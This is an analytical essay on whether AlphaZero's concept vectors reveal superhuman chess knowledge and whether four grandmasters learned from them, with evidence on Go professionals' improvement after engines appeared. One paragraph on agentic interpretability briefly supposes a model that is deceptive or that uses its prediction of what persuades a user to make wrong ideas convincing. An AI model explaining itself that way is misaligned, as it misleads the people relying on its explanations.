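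A concept can pass the novelty test while being well represented in human games, as long as AlphaZero's games represent it slightly better. Take v = (0, 0.5, 0) from the earlier example, and suppose the best single direction for human games is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the best for AlphaZero's games is (0, 0.8, 0.6). The human direction leaves a squared error of 0.16 and AlphaZero's leaves 0.09, so the novelty score is 0.07. The concept passes even though the human direction accounts for 36% of v's squared length.

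The concept vectors also have an advantage because they come from positions in AlphaZero's own games. A basis from the same kind of games would probably rebuild them better even if the ideas were familiar. To measure this advantage, one could score vectors for well-known concepts found in the same games.

The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. About 24 of every 1,000 candidates passed the teachability filter, and 17 or 18 passed both.

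### Testing whether the vectors affect AlphaZero's moves

Nobody has the right answers for a new concept, so Schut and colleagues tested their optimisation method on known ones. They used some labelled examples to find a vector, then checked how often the inequalities held on others. In layer 19, the inequalities held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes from a collection of chess puzzles, and 76% for concepts from Stockfish's code. A random vector would score about 50%. For the pieces, as few as ten examples often sufficed.

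A vector can predict a concept without influencing play, so the researchers also ran an amplification test. They pushed the activations towards the concept vector while the network was choosing a move:

new z = (1 − α) · z + α · β · (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) · v

Here α and β control the size of the push, and ‖z‖ / ‖v‖ adjusts for the lengths of the two vectors. The researchers tested this on the strategic puzzles, using 100 positions for each theme, and counted how often the network's preferred move was among the accepted solutions. Amplifying a theme's vector could increase the number of puzzles solved, especially for vectors that had done well in the earlier test, but too strong a push reduced it. On the themes used to set β, the score in layer 23 fell from 59 to 40 when β rose from 0.01 to 2.

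This is better evidence than a probe provides, because changing the activations changed the moves. But the puzzles had human-labelled themes, so the test supports the method in general and doesn't show that any of the newly discovered vectors influences AlphaZero's choices.

Activation patching could provide such a test. Researchers replace some of the activations for one position with those from a slightly altered position and check whether the network's output changes. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses this method to study how the policy network of Leela Chess Zero takes future moves into account. If one of the new concepts leads the network to choose a plan, swapping only the part of the activations along the concept's vector should make that choice less likely.

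### Is it superhuman knowledge?

Schut and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that AlphaZero has superhuman knowledge, by which they mean either new ideas or new ways of reasoning with existing ones. The evidence is stronger for new ways of using existing ideas. In one concept they describe in detail, AlphaZero provokes a pawn move that weakens the opponent's position. This is a familiar device, but here it makes a later queen sacrifice possible. The researchers concede that it isn't clear exactly what the examples of this concept have in common.

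They suspect that people and AlphaZero differ mainly in which ideas each considers relevant to a position. A grandmaster who has started an attack on one side of the board tends to continue it there, while AlphaZero switches sides more readily. Wu similarly thinks that the hard part of a move like move 37 is judging when it works.

The method examines the games people play rather than what they know, so it doesn't establish that AlphaZero has ideas no person has. An idea that is rare in grandmaster games could still be familiar to grandmasters, who may avoid it because it is too risky or takes too much calculation with the clock running. Schut and colleagues note that people choose practical moves for such reasons.

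The researchers reply that the alternatives are more subjective. Any verbal description of a new concept will resemble existing concepts, because the words already have meanings. That is a good reason to measure novelty in games, but it doesn't make games a complete record of human knowledge. The grandmasters' comments are more direct evidence, and they vary. One grandmaster called part of an AlphaZero line "something new", while another comment described AlphaZero's choice as "technically strong but again within [the] human perspective".

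The fact that AlphaZero learned something late in training is also weak evidence that people don't know it. McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's development with the history of human opening play and found notable differences. A program that learns things in a different order may learn something late that people have known for a century. Schut and colleagues added the novelty filter for this reason.

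Schut and colleagues represent concepts as straight directions in the activations, which is less of a problem for the claim. They call linearity a strong assumption, but point out that linear methods have found complex concepts in many kinds of networks. If AlphaZero stores some concepts nonlinearly, the method will mostly miss them, so there may be more to find. The probing study suggests that AlphaZero does this. For Stockfish's measures of threats and material imbalance, the probes' accuracy peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. By the later layers, which Schut and colleagues searched, the information had either gone or become nonlinear.

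The preference for few neurons could do more harm. Networks often store more features than they have neurons (superposition), so one neuron may respond to several unrelated features. The method may therefore choose a vector that mixes several ideas over one that represents a single idea spread across many neurons, because the second has a higher norm. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) deals with this by first splitting the activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) combines a similar technique with comparing chosen and rejected lines. Such methods may give cleaner concepts, but someone still has to work out what each feature means and whether people already know it.

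It is also unclear how far the concepts apply beyond the kind of position they came from. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues analysed only standard chess. It studies a different network, which plays at an Elo rating of 2750 without search but drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. The pieces move the same way in both games, so much of that network's skill seems to depend on familiar arrangements. AlphaZero may not have the same weakness, but testing its concepts on Chess960 positions would help show whether they are general ideas or patterns tied to certain openings.

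Finally, a concept that one network can teach another may still be too hard for a person to learn. The student network has the same structure as its teacher, and training can adjust all its parameters directly. The researchers acknowledge in the preprint that teaching people may be inherently different. They therefore tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, who did better on most of them after seeing AlphaZero's solutions.

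Outsiders can check only part of this work. Schut and colleagues published the prototypes used in the human study, so anyone can analyse those positions with a current engine. But AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so nobody outside DeepMind can rerun the filters. Leela Chess Zero, which is open source, would be the obvious engine to use in trying to reproduce the method.

### Describing a concept in words

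The method produces vectors and puzzles but no descriptions. To get some idea of what a new concept means, Schut and colleagues looked for known concepts that tend to appear in the same positions. They drew a graph with a link wherever one concept's presence helped predict another's. The concept with the queen sacrifice, for example, had strong links to space and recapturing material.

These links are only loose clues. The graph contains 29% of all possible links, so a typical concept is linked to many others. A player who learns that a concept involves space and recaptures still doesn't know which move to look for. But the links do carry some information. When the researchers trained a student network on one concept, it improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones.

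Language models can now attempt a fuller description. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, score an explanation by how well the motifs it mentions carry over to new positions. The leading language models scored surprisingly poorly when simply asked to explain a move, because they often described superficial features of the board. Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, has the models look for properties that appear in one continuation but not the other, much as Schut and colleagues compare a chosen line with a rejected one. One example in the paper compares a move that Viswanathan Anand played against Magnus Carlsen in 2019 with the move Stockfish preferred.

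BinProp nearly tripled the average score without further training the models, and it also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi. Comparing two continuations therefore seems a good way to find ideas that apply to more than one position, even without a concept vector. A description in words is also much easier for a player to check. But it has to use existing vocabulary, so an idea like AlphaZero's queen retreat may lose what is new about it. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the grandmasters positions and solutions without describing the concept.

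## Did grandmasters learn the concepts they were taught?

The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They solved about a quarter of the puzzles before seeing any of AlphaZero's solutions, and nearly half of a new set afterwards. That gain is probably more than luck, but it is much less clear that they learned the specific concepts. They could also have improved by noticing what sort of move AlphaZero tends to choose.

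### How the study worked

Kramnik was world champion until 2007, and Hou has held the women's title. Vachier-Lagrave won the world blitz championship in 2021, and Gukesh became world champion in 2024, after the study. Schut and colleagues chose players this strong because they suspected that only experts at the frontier of human knowledge could learn AlphaZero's concepts. Kramnik was already familiar with AlphaZero because he had co-written two papers with three of the researchers about using it to explore alternative rules for chess.

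Each player went through three phases:

1. They solved 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts, and wrote a summary of their thinking.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's solutions. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, these consisted of a main line and a few relevant variations.
3. They solved new puzzles on the same concepts, without help.

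The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. Each player worked on different concepts, 13 in all across the group, because the researchers couldn't tell in advance which ones people could learn and wanted to try as many as possible. The players' time was limited, so each had a fixed amount of time to study the solutions.

Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to, or what the concepts were. A player with 12 solved puzzles, four from each of three concepts, had to work out which ones belonged together. There are 5,775 ways to sort them into three groups of four. Even with the puzzles sorted, four examples aren't many for learning a subtle idea. A player could more easily have picked up something common to all 12, such as AlphaZero's willingness to play slow moves.

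An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues add that the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as incorrect. This rule removes some lucky guesses, but a judge who knows which answers came after the lesson may read the reasoning in those more generously. After the lesson, the players had also seen a dozen or more of AlphaZero's plans, so they knew better what an acceptable reason looked like.

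### The scores

The preprint gives percentages, and the 2025 paper gives the number of puzzles solved. The totals in the last row are not from either paper.

| Grandmaster | Before the solutions | After the solutions | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
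| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

Schut and colleagues don't say which player got which score. They give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which fits the preprint's figure of 44% (7 out of 16). One puzzle seems to have dropped out of the count without anyone updating the percentage.

If we treat every puzzle as an independent trial, the standard error of the pooled gain is

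√(0.25 × 0.75 / 52 + 0.47 × 0.53 / 51) ≈ 0.092

and a rough 95% interval runs from 4 to 40 percentage points. Because the researchers assigned puzzles to phases at random, this interval also allows for the chance that the third phase happened to get easier puzzles.

Each player solved many puzzles, so the results aren't independent. Treating the four players as the units of analysis gives an interval of 1 to 45 points for the gain. If the fourth player's missing puzzle counts as a failure, the interval is −1 to 46. Either way, some gain is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

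The first player accounts for five of the eleven extra puzzles solved. The other three players improved from 33% to 49%, and the interval for their gain includes zero. It would be unfair to drop the first player for having improved the most, but this shows how much the result depends on one person. That player's initial score of 0 out of 12 was also probably a little unlucky, so some of their 42-point gain may be a return to their usual level.

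The paper also analyses the results by concept. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The researchers give a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. The smallest value that fits the published totals is 0.32, which would require five concepts up by two puzzles, three up by one, three unchanged and two down by one. The average gain would then be 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven. That is still significant by the usual standard, but the gain might not be significant if the changes were spread less evenly.

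### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

On one concept that the paper describes in detail, a grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four. In one of the first-phase puzzles, the grandmaster chose to put a bishop on e3 for White's ninth move, a natural choice that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead put the bishop on g5, where Black could chase it away by moving a pawn to h6. The bishop would then go to e3 anyway, so the only difference would be that Black's pawn stood on h6 instead of h7.

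AlphaZero's main line shows why this matters:

1. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there.
2. Black moves a knight to g4, which opens a line for Black's bishop to attack the queen.
3. White lets the queen go and captures the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop.

White has given up a queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, which is nine points for seven by the beginner's count. But White can keep bringing out pieces while Black's king is exposed, and Schut and colleagues say White is better. If Black's pawn were still on h7, White would be lost.

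*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* points out a simpler benefit of the bishop move. If White plays the bishop to e3 at once, Black can exchange knights, move the other knight to h5, push a pawn to f5 and get a good position. That push is less effective once Black has a pawn on h6. A player could choose AlphaZero's move for this reason without seeing the queen sacrifice.

In the second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2 and later gives up the b-pawn in front of its own king by pushing it. The grandmaster missed this as well, then explained that the queen move stops a Black knight from reaching e4, protects f4 and prepares the pawn push, which the grandmaster called "not natural". The explanation is competent, but the grandmaster gave it after seeing the answer.

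The two new puzzles that the grandmaster solved after the lesson are only slightly better evidence. Suppose a player has a 25% chance of solving each puzzle and learns nothing. The chance of solving none of the first four and at least two of the next four is about 8%. With 13 concepts in the study, we would expect about one to show such a jump by luck. The researchers only speculate that people can learn this concept.

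### Moves that the players found and rejected

Sometimes a grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it. In one puzzle from the preprint, AlphaZero's move was pawn to a4 on move 18, which the grandmaster rejected because Black could reply with rook to c5.

A specific reply is normally a good reason to reject a move, but AlphaZero still preferred the pawn move, so it didn't evaluate the rook reply as a refutation. The grandmaster could have found the pawn move without a new concept, but needed to know what White should do after the rook reached c5.

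The preprint also reports cases from the third phase in which a grandmaster named AlphaZero's move but chose another. Schut and colleagues list overthinking as a possible influence on the scores. These cases matter for interpreting the study because solving a puzzle requires both thinking of the move and judging it to be best. Suppose a player thinks of AlphaZero's move in 40% of puzzles and chooses it in five-eighths of those, for a score of 25%. If a lesson leads the player to think of the move in 75% of puzzles, and they still choose it in five-eighths of those, the score rises to 47%. The whole gain in the study could have happened this way, without the players getting any better at judging AlphaZero's ideas.

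It could also have come about in other ways, and the published totals don't show which explanation is right. The players' written summaries might, since they record moves that a player considered as well as the one they chose. The researchers could count how often each player mentioned AlphaZero's move in each phase, but nobody else can, because they have kept the individual answers private to protect the players.

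The grandmasters who rejected these moves had thought of them on their own and didn't know that AlphaZero had chosen them, whereas Redmond knew that AlphaGo had played move 37 and could take the program's strength into account. The third phase shows that a few examples of AlphaZero's style were not always enough to make a player trust a move they had already found. It doesn't show whether the grandmasters would still have rejected the moves if they had known that a stronger player recommended them.

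Some of the grandmasters' answers that were marked wrong may not have been mistakes, because the scoring gives no credit for an equally good move that AlphaZero didn't choose. It would be fairer to have a strong engine measure how much worse each answer is than the best move. Players would then show an improvement if they went from bad moves to nearly best ones, but not if they only switched from an equally good move to AlphaZero's choice.

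### Did they learn concepts or a style of play?

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They argue that top players are probably less susceptible, because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas.

That is a reasonable point, but a player who habitually looks for such ideas may still not know how often they will be the answer in these puzzles. The researchers chose puzzles on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so surprising answers were probably common. The players would have discovered this in the second phase.

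A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose every puzzle has one natural move and one surprising move, AlphaZero chooses the surprising one 80% of the time, and the player can't tell which puzzles those are. If the player chooses the surprising move in a fraction s of puzzles, the expected score is

0.8 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s

A player who chooses the surprising move 8% of the time scores 25%, and one who chooses it 45% of the time scores 47%. A player could therefore make the whole gain by becoming much more willing to choose surprising moves, without understanding when they work. In a real game the same change could make the player worse, because most surprising moves are bad.

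*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* gives a different reason to doubt that the players learned concepts. Strong players often notice a familiar idea in a position but don't play it because they miss a critical move in the variations. On this view, the grandmasters missed AlphaZero's moves mainly because they calculate less well than AlphaZero.

This explanation is convincing for the bishop move to g5. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, and whether the sacrifice works depends on the position of one pawn, which a player has to check by calculation. The rejected pawn move to a4 seems to fit too. But the explanation can't easily account for the rise in scores, since nobody becomes much better at calculation by studying a dozen solutions. The players may have calculated no better than before, but started calculating moves they would previously have dismissed. That would be a useful lesson,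 though much more general than any of the 13 concepts.

The study could have tested this by including some third-phase puzzles on concepts that the player had not studied. Players who had learned only a general lesson would have improved about equally on both kinds of puzzle, while those who had learned the concepts would have improved more on puzzles about the concepts they had studied. The researchers made such a comparison for the student network but not for the players.

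Bau Lab's *Week 10*, course notes on how people can learn from AI systems, describes the study as "active teaching". Another comparison group could study AlphaZero's solutions to randomly chosen positions. This would show whether choosing examples by concept teaches people more than just watching a strong engine, a comparison that Michie's test of whether a machine can teach requires.

These tests would need many more puzzles. If players solved 47% of puzzles on concepts they had studied and 35% on others, the researchers would need about 260 puzzles of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The whole third phase had 51. Four world-class players couldn't reasonably solve that many. A few dozen ordinary grandmasters could, but the researchers suspect that less expert players might need other ways of teaching.

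Even a study with enough puzzles would need to test whether the learning lasts and whether it helps in games. This study measured neither. A player given a puzzle knows there is something to find, but in a game the player must decide when to spend limited time looking. The forum post *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* describes grandmasters as improving "their own play" by observing AlphaZero, which goes further than the evidence. Gukesh's world title doesn't show that the training helped in games either, since a top player's preparation includes far more than a few dozen puzzles.

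### How strongly the researchers state the result

In the preprint's abstract, Schut and colleagues wrote that they "show that this is possible", meaning that people can learn from the knowledge hidden in AI systems. Two years later, the abstract on their Oxford research group's website described the human study as "preliminary" and small in scale, and the result as a proof of concept.

The journal's version is less consistent. It says that only a larger study could support statistical conclusions, but also calls the average gain statistically significant. Its abstract still presents the study as "showing that machine-guided discovery and teaching is possible at the highest human level". The more cautious wording fits the data better. Four players improved at matching AlphaZero's moves after seeing some of its solutions, and nobody has yet separated the effect of the concepts from that of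 seeing the solutions.

The players' comments don't settle whether they learned the concepts. They called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", which suggests that they found AlphaZero's moves convincing once they could follow the lines. But one described an idea as "hard to spot" even after seeing the solution, and that player may not have expected to find the next example alone.

### Why a grandmaster and AlphaZero choose differently

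Schut and colleagues suggest two main reasons. The first is that people and AlphaZero start with different biases about which ideas matter in a position. For example, AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than people do. Its queen sacrifice and its pawn push in front of its own king both break rules that players learn early, so a grandmaster may dismiss such moves before calculating very far.

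Rules about material and king safety save time and usually point to good moves, so the expectations people form from them aren't simply errors. A player who abandoned the rules after seeing a dozen exceptions would have to calculate far more and would probably lose more games. It would be more useful to learn how to recognise the exceptions, which is difficult if every example is one. A puzzle set could help by including similar positions where the natural move is right, such as the bishop puzzle with one pawn moved so that the sacrifice fails.

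The second reason is that people and AlphaZero have different aims. AlphaZero's training rewards the best play against an equally strong opponent, while a human player can exploit an opponent's limited skill, time or energy. Suppose one move gives an expected score of 0.55 against perfect play. Another gives only 0.50, but 30% of human opponents will answer it badly, which would raise the expected score to 0.90. Against people, the second move is worth

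0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.62

so a grandmaster may correctly prefer it in a tournament. In the study, it would count as a wrong answer. The puzzles had no human opponent to exploit, but players who have made practical choices for decades may make them out of habit. If so, some of the gain may reflect the players' realising that they should answer as if they were playing against a perfect opponent.

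If practical habits caused many of the wrong answers, players should do better when told to assume perfect replies, even without seeing any solutions. That instruction should help less if players dismissed good moves because of their expectations about material or king safety.

### Teaching through questions and answers

The researchers propose letting grandmasters play their own solution to each puzzle against AlphaZero, so that they could see from its replies why it had chosen a different move. The researchers also think that players might gain deeper insights with unlimited time.

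This would help most with a case like the pawn move to a4. A grandmaster who was worried about the rook move to c5 could play it and see White's answer. A fixed solution helps only if it covers the reply that worries the reader. Players can already test replies this way with the published puzzles and a free engine, though that engine may answer differently from AlphaZero.

However, an engine that replies only with moves leaves the player to work out the general idea, and it cannot detect what the player has misunderstood. Been Kim, who co-wrote the study, has since proposed using language models for this kind of teaching. Kim (2025) argues in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a model should actively help people understand it through conversation, with the aim of teaching them concepts that may be superhuman. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues write in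 *Agentic Interpretability*, a short summary of the proposal, that the model would track what the user knows and use this to help the user understand the model accurately. Such a model might detect that a grandmaster had understood the pawn move but not the answer to the rook move, and choose the next example accordingly.

The approach depends on the model's cooperation. Kim accepts that it may be less suitable for high-stakes situations where the model might be deceptive, and that it may explain the model less completely than other methods. Chess players can check for a misleading explanation by calculating or by running another engine. In subjects without such checks, a model that can predict what will persuade a particular user could make wrong ideas more convincing as well as right ones.

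*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post on work done with Kim and others, describes a way to get a model to explain something it has learned. The researchers add a new word to the model's vocabulary, train the word to stand for a concept in a dataset, and ask the model to describe the word in English. To test the description, they substitute it for the new word in the model's instructions and check whether the model behaves the same way.

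This could supply the verbal descriptions that the grandmasters never received, if someone adapted it to a model that plays chess well. The substitution test also helps catch explanations that merely sound plausible, because a description that omits something important should change the model's behaviour. But the test only checks how a description affects the model. A phrase may produce the right behaviour because of associations in the model that people don't share, so researchers would still have to test any passing description on players, using new positions and a comparison group.

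## What have professional players learned from engines since 2016?

The study with grandmasters had four players and about a hundred puzzles. Professional Go provides a much larger natural experiment. Players could study AlphaGo's games starting in March 2016, and in 2017 they could start running superhuman engines themselves. The rules forbid engines during official games, so any improvement there must come from what players learned beforehand. Their openings improved, mostly after those engines appeared. But players also memorised many of the engines' recommendations, so better moves don't always mean better understanding.

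### The gap between human and engine moves

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, measured how much each human move costs compared with an engine's choice:

gap = V(position after the engine's move) − V(position after the player's move)

V is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. Leela Zero is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaGo Zero. If the engine's move would give the player a 52% chance and the player's own move would give 49%, the gap is 3 percentage points. If both choose the same move, the gap is zero.

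The researchers calculated the gap for 1.36 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. The average gap was 3.5 points and the median was 1.7, so a minority of bad moves accounted for much of the total.

The study then compared three periods. The first ended with AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. In the second, players could study AlphaGo's finished games. The third began in October 2017 with the release of Leela Zero, which was soon followed by analysis programs such as Lizzie. Lizzie shows several candidate moves, the chance of winning after each, and the continuation the engine expects. A player can also enter any other move to see how the engine would answer and how much the move lowers the player's chance of winning.

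The gap barely changed in the second period and fell considerably in the third. Nearly all of the fall came in the first 50 moves. From move 51 to move 140, the average gap was almost the same after Leela Zero as before AlphaGo.

The measure may hide some improvement in the middle game. A three-point mistake reduces the chance of winning by more in a close game than in a nearly decided one. If players now come out of the opening closer to level, the same later mistakes will cause larger drops in the chance of winning. Measuring mistakes in points of territory would avoid this problem.

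A larger study found a similar improvement in the opening. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed the first 30 moves of 24,973 games played by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019. Before the engines of 2017, players lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of winning chance per move. That loss fell by 0.76 points afterwards. Each player makes 15 of the 30 moves, so the gain adds up to about 11 points. By the engine's estimate, a player who improved this much would have a 61% chance of winning an otherwise even game against an opponent who hadn't improved.

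Players under 27 improved more than older ones, but their extra gain was much smaller later in the game. It averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180, which implies about 0.02 points per move after move 30, a tenth of the extra gain in the opening.

### Why did players improve when they did?

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, all from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. Move quality changed comparatively little for 66 years and then rose by about 0.6 percentage points per move, which doesn't look like steady yearly improvement.

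Having a program to practise against was also not enough to make players improve. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program far weaker than professionals. They compare this with Gaessler and Piezunka's finding that the chess computers of the 1970s to 1990s helped only players who were weaker than the machines.

The two studies of the gap date the change differently. Choi and colleagues date it to February 2017, when an update gave Leela, an earlier engine by the same programmer as Leela Zero, a neural network like AlphaGo's. Their fitted trend makes the extra improvement, in percentage points per move,

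0.116 × q − 1.007

where q counts quarters from the start of 2015. This gives about 0.15 points in the spring of 2017, 0.27 in the summer and 1.3 by the end of 2019. So even in their data, most of the improvement came after Leela Zero. A straight line can't show exactly when it began.

Some of the later improvement could also be delayed learning from AlphaGo's games. In May 2017, only five months before Leela Zero appeared, DeepMind released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Open-source engines also gave players more material to study. There were roughly 120 AlphaGo games, but players could use an open-source engine to analyze any position they liked.

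Another comparison is between players doing South Korea's compulsory military service and other players. Shin, Kim and Kim reasoned that players in the army couldn't study much with engines because they had little time and no powerful computer. The table shows how much more the other players improved, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Period | New material available | Extra improvement outside the army (points per move) | 95% interval |
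|---|---|---|---|
| Before AlphaGo (a check on the effect of service itself) | None | −0.08 | −0.26 to 0.10 |
| March 2016 to October 2017 | AlphaGo's games | 0.08 | −0.18 to 0.34 |
| After October 2017 | Open-source engines | 0.28 | 0.09 to 0.46 |

Only the last estimate is clearly above zero. But the last two intervals overlap considerably, so this comparison alone can't show that players learned more from engines than from AlphaGo's games. Soldiers also had less contact with other professionals. They may have missed the engines themselves, or the new openings that everyone else was picking up from players who used engines.

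Choi and colleagues found that Chinese and Korean players improved more than Japanese players, who had probably taken up engines more slowly. This also fits the explanation that engines caused the improvement, although the researchers had no records of who used one. I would put most weight on the timing, the failure of Crazy Stone to help, and the larger gains in groups with more access, which together make a fairly strong case that superhuman engines caused most of the change.

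### Evaluations on demand are not explanations

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned once they could observe the engine's "reasoning processes", and take this as support for explainable AI. But Lizzie shows win probabilities and continuations, not why one position is better than another. Choi and colleagues seem to describe what happened better. They say that engines of this kind don't explain their choices, but that people can still learn by repeatedly comparing their own choices with the engine's.

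The Go record suggests that professionals learn more from engine evaluations they can request than from finished games. It provides very little evidence about explanations in words, because the engines gave none. Fan Hui's commentaries had offered some since 2016, but they covered only eight games, so the lack of visible improvement in the following year is weak evidence against explanations in general.

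A player who can query an engine can try a reply that never occurred in a finished game. This would have helped the grandmaster who rejected AlphaZero's pawn move because of a rook reply.

The units an engine uses may also affect how easily players learn from it. In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse says KataGo was immediately more useful for teaching than earlier engines because it estimates the score in points. Human players already judge positions by counting points, so they can compare KataGo's estimate with their own count and look for the part of the board where the two differ. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helped.

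### How much did players simply memorise?

A small gap doesn't show that a player understands the moves. Shin, Kim and Kim tested their measure on a 13-year-old professional who admitted using an engine in an online game in 2020. Her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.0 points in that game and 2.4 in her other games. The smaller gap reflected the engine's help, but a player who had memorised the same moves at home would have received the same score.

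Shin and colleagues tried to rule out memorisation as the explanation for professionals' improvement. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but quality also rose among the other 60%. It rose at moves 21 to 50 as well, even though about 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game in the database by move 21. Quality also rose on moves played just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommendation.

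These results make it very unlikely that players only memorised long sequences from the first move. They are weaker evidence against memorisation of shorter sequences. Many standard sequences, called joseki, take place in one corner, and a player can repeat one even when the rest of the board is new. Players can also memorise answers to common deviations, or learn a move that is nearly as good as the engine's first choice.

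Corner sequences changed a great deal. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined the first eight alternating moves in each corner in about 52,500 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The four most common patterns made up 8–13% of those played before 2017 and as much as 37% afterwards. The most popular new pattern was hardly ever played before the engines and soon reached 18.7%.

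A concentration index, the sum of the squared shares of all the patterns, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. The inverse of the index is the number of equally common patterns that would produce the same concentration, and it fell from about 200 to about 20. Professionals also spent less time on these sequences and more on later moves, as one would expect if they had prepared the sequences in advance.

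The strongest players converged the most on the same corner patterns. In 2021, ten patterns made up 67% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 53% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that top players can better work out why an engine's pattern is good and how to continue from it. The figures show only which patterns players chose, so they can't confirm this explanation. Top players may also spend more time with engines, or lose more when they choose an inferior opening. In the earlier study of move quality, however, the weaker professionals improved slightly more.

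Players can converge on a few corner patterns and still produce new games by combining the patterns differently and leaving them at different points. Shin and colleagues found that after 2016, games began to differ from all previous ones at an earlier move. Adding 600,000 engine moves to the database hardly changed the result, so players weren't just repeating games that engines would play.

They suggest that this novelty helped improve decisions. Their regression gives the following average quality, relative to ordinary moves before superhuman engines:

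| Type of move | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The move that first makes a game new | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

The new moves improved by 1.1 points, compared with 0.6 for other moves. They had been clearly worse than the others and were still slightly worse afterwards. Each game has only one such move among its first 60, so these moves directly account for only about 3% of the total improvement, though a new move could also lead to better moves later in the game. The study leaves open whether novelty caused the improvement.

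Players can't rely on joseki throughout the middle game, so better play there would be stronger evidence of understanding. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for a change in style across whole games. They added random stones and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together in KataGo's forecast of who will own each point. From this they calculated a measure of tension, which is high when a move in one place affects many others.

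Professional games have had more tension since 2016, which suggests that players leave more of the board unsettled, but the rise began around 2008, when the best programs were still much weaker than professionals. More tension isn't a sign of better play, because beginners' games have the most. In balanced positions, professionals' error rates still rise steadily through the late middle game, while engines' seem to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues think that people have learned to enter more complex positions but still find them harder to handle than engines do. The first claim fits the data, but their title credits AI more than the timing supports.

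### Have chess players taken up AlphaZero's ideas?

The economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta used AlphaZero's arrival as a natural experiment. In the part of their abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), they claim to provide the first causal evidence that an AI trained without human examples affects how people produce ideas.

One idea players could have copied from AlphaZero is advancing the rook's pawn, the pawn at the edge of the board. A player pushes it towards the enemy king, often to the sixth rank, where it takes away the king's escape squares and can support an attack much later. Players used such attacks long before AlphaZero, but its games made them look useful in more positions. *Game Changer*, by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, has a chapter on the theme.

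Grandmasters' use of this pawn push is easy to count, and a sudden rise after AlphaZero's games came out would be good evidence that they had adopted the idea, but weaker evidence of how they learned it. Chess professionals had used superhuman engines for years before AlphaZero, and from 2018 they could also consult Leela Chess Zero, which learned in much the same way. A player might push the pawn because of AlphaZero's games, because an engine recommended it, or because a rival had just won with it. The difference between learning from finished games and learning from evaluations on demand is much clearer in Go.

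A count also would not show whether players had learned when the advance works. If they had, their pawn pushes in unfamiliar positions should lower a strong engine's evaluation of their position by less than before.

### What professionals say about moves they can't explain

Lee Sedol said after his match that AlphaGo's moves had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right. He needed time to adjust to its style and felt he had to study more. He didn't claim to have found new principles to replace those he had lost confidence in.

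In interviews that Choi and colleagues quote, Shin Jin-seo, now the world's top player, says that professionals used to replay a game together and argue about which moves were mistakes, but that engines have made this discussion almost meaningless. If the chance of winning falls from 60% to 40% after a move, the move was an error. He also looks at the engine's suggestions and uses the engine to predict his opponents' openings. He can quickly and usually reliably find out whether a move is good, but he still has to work out why himself.

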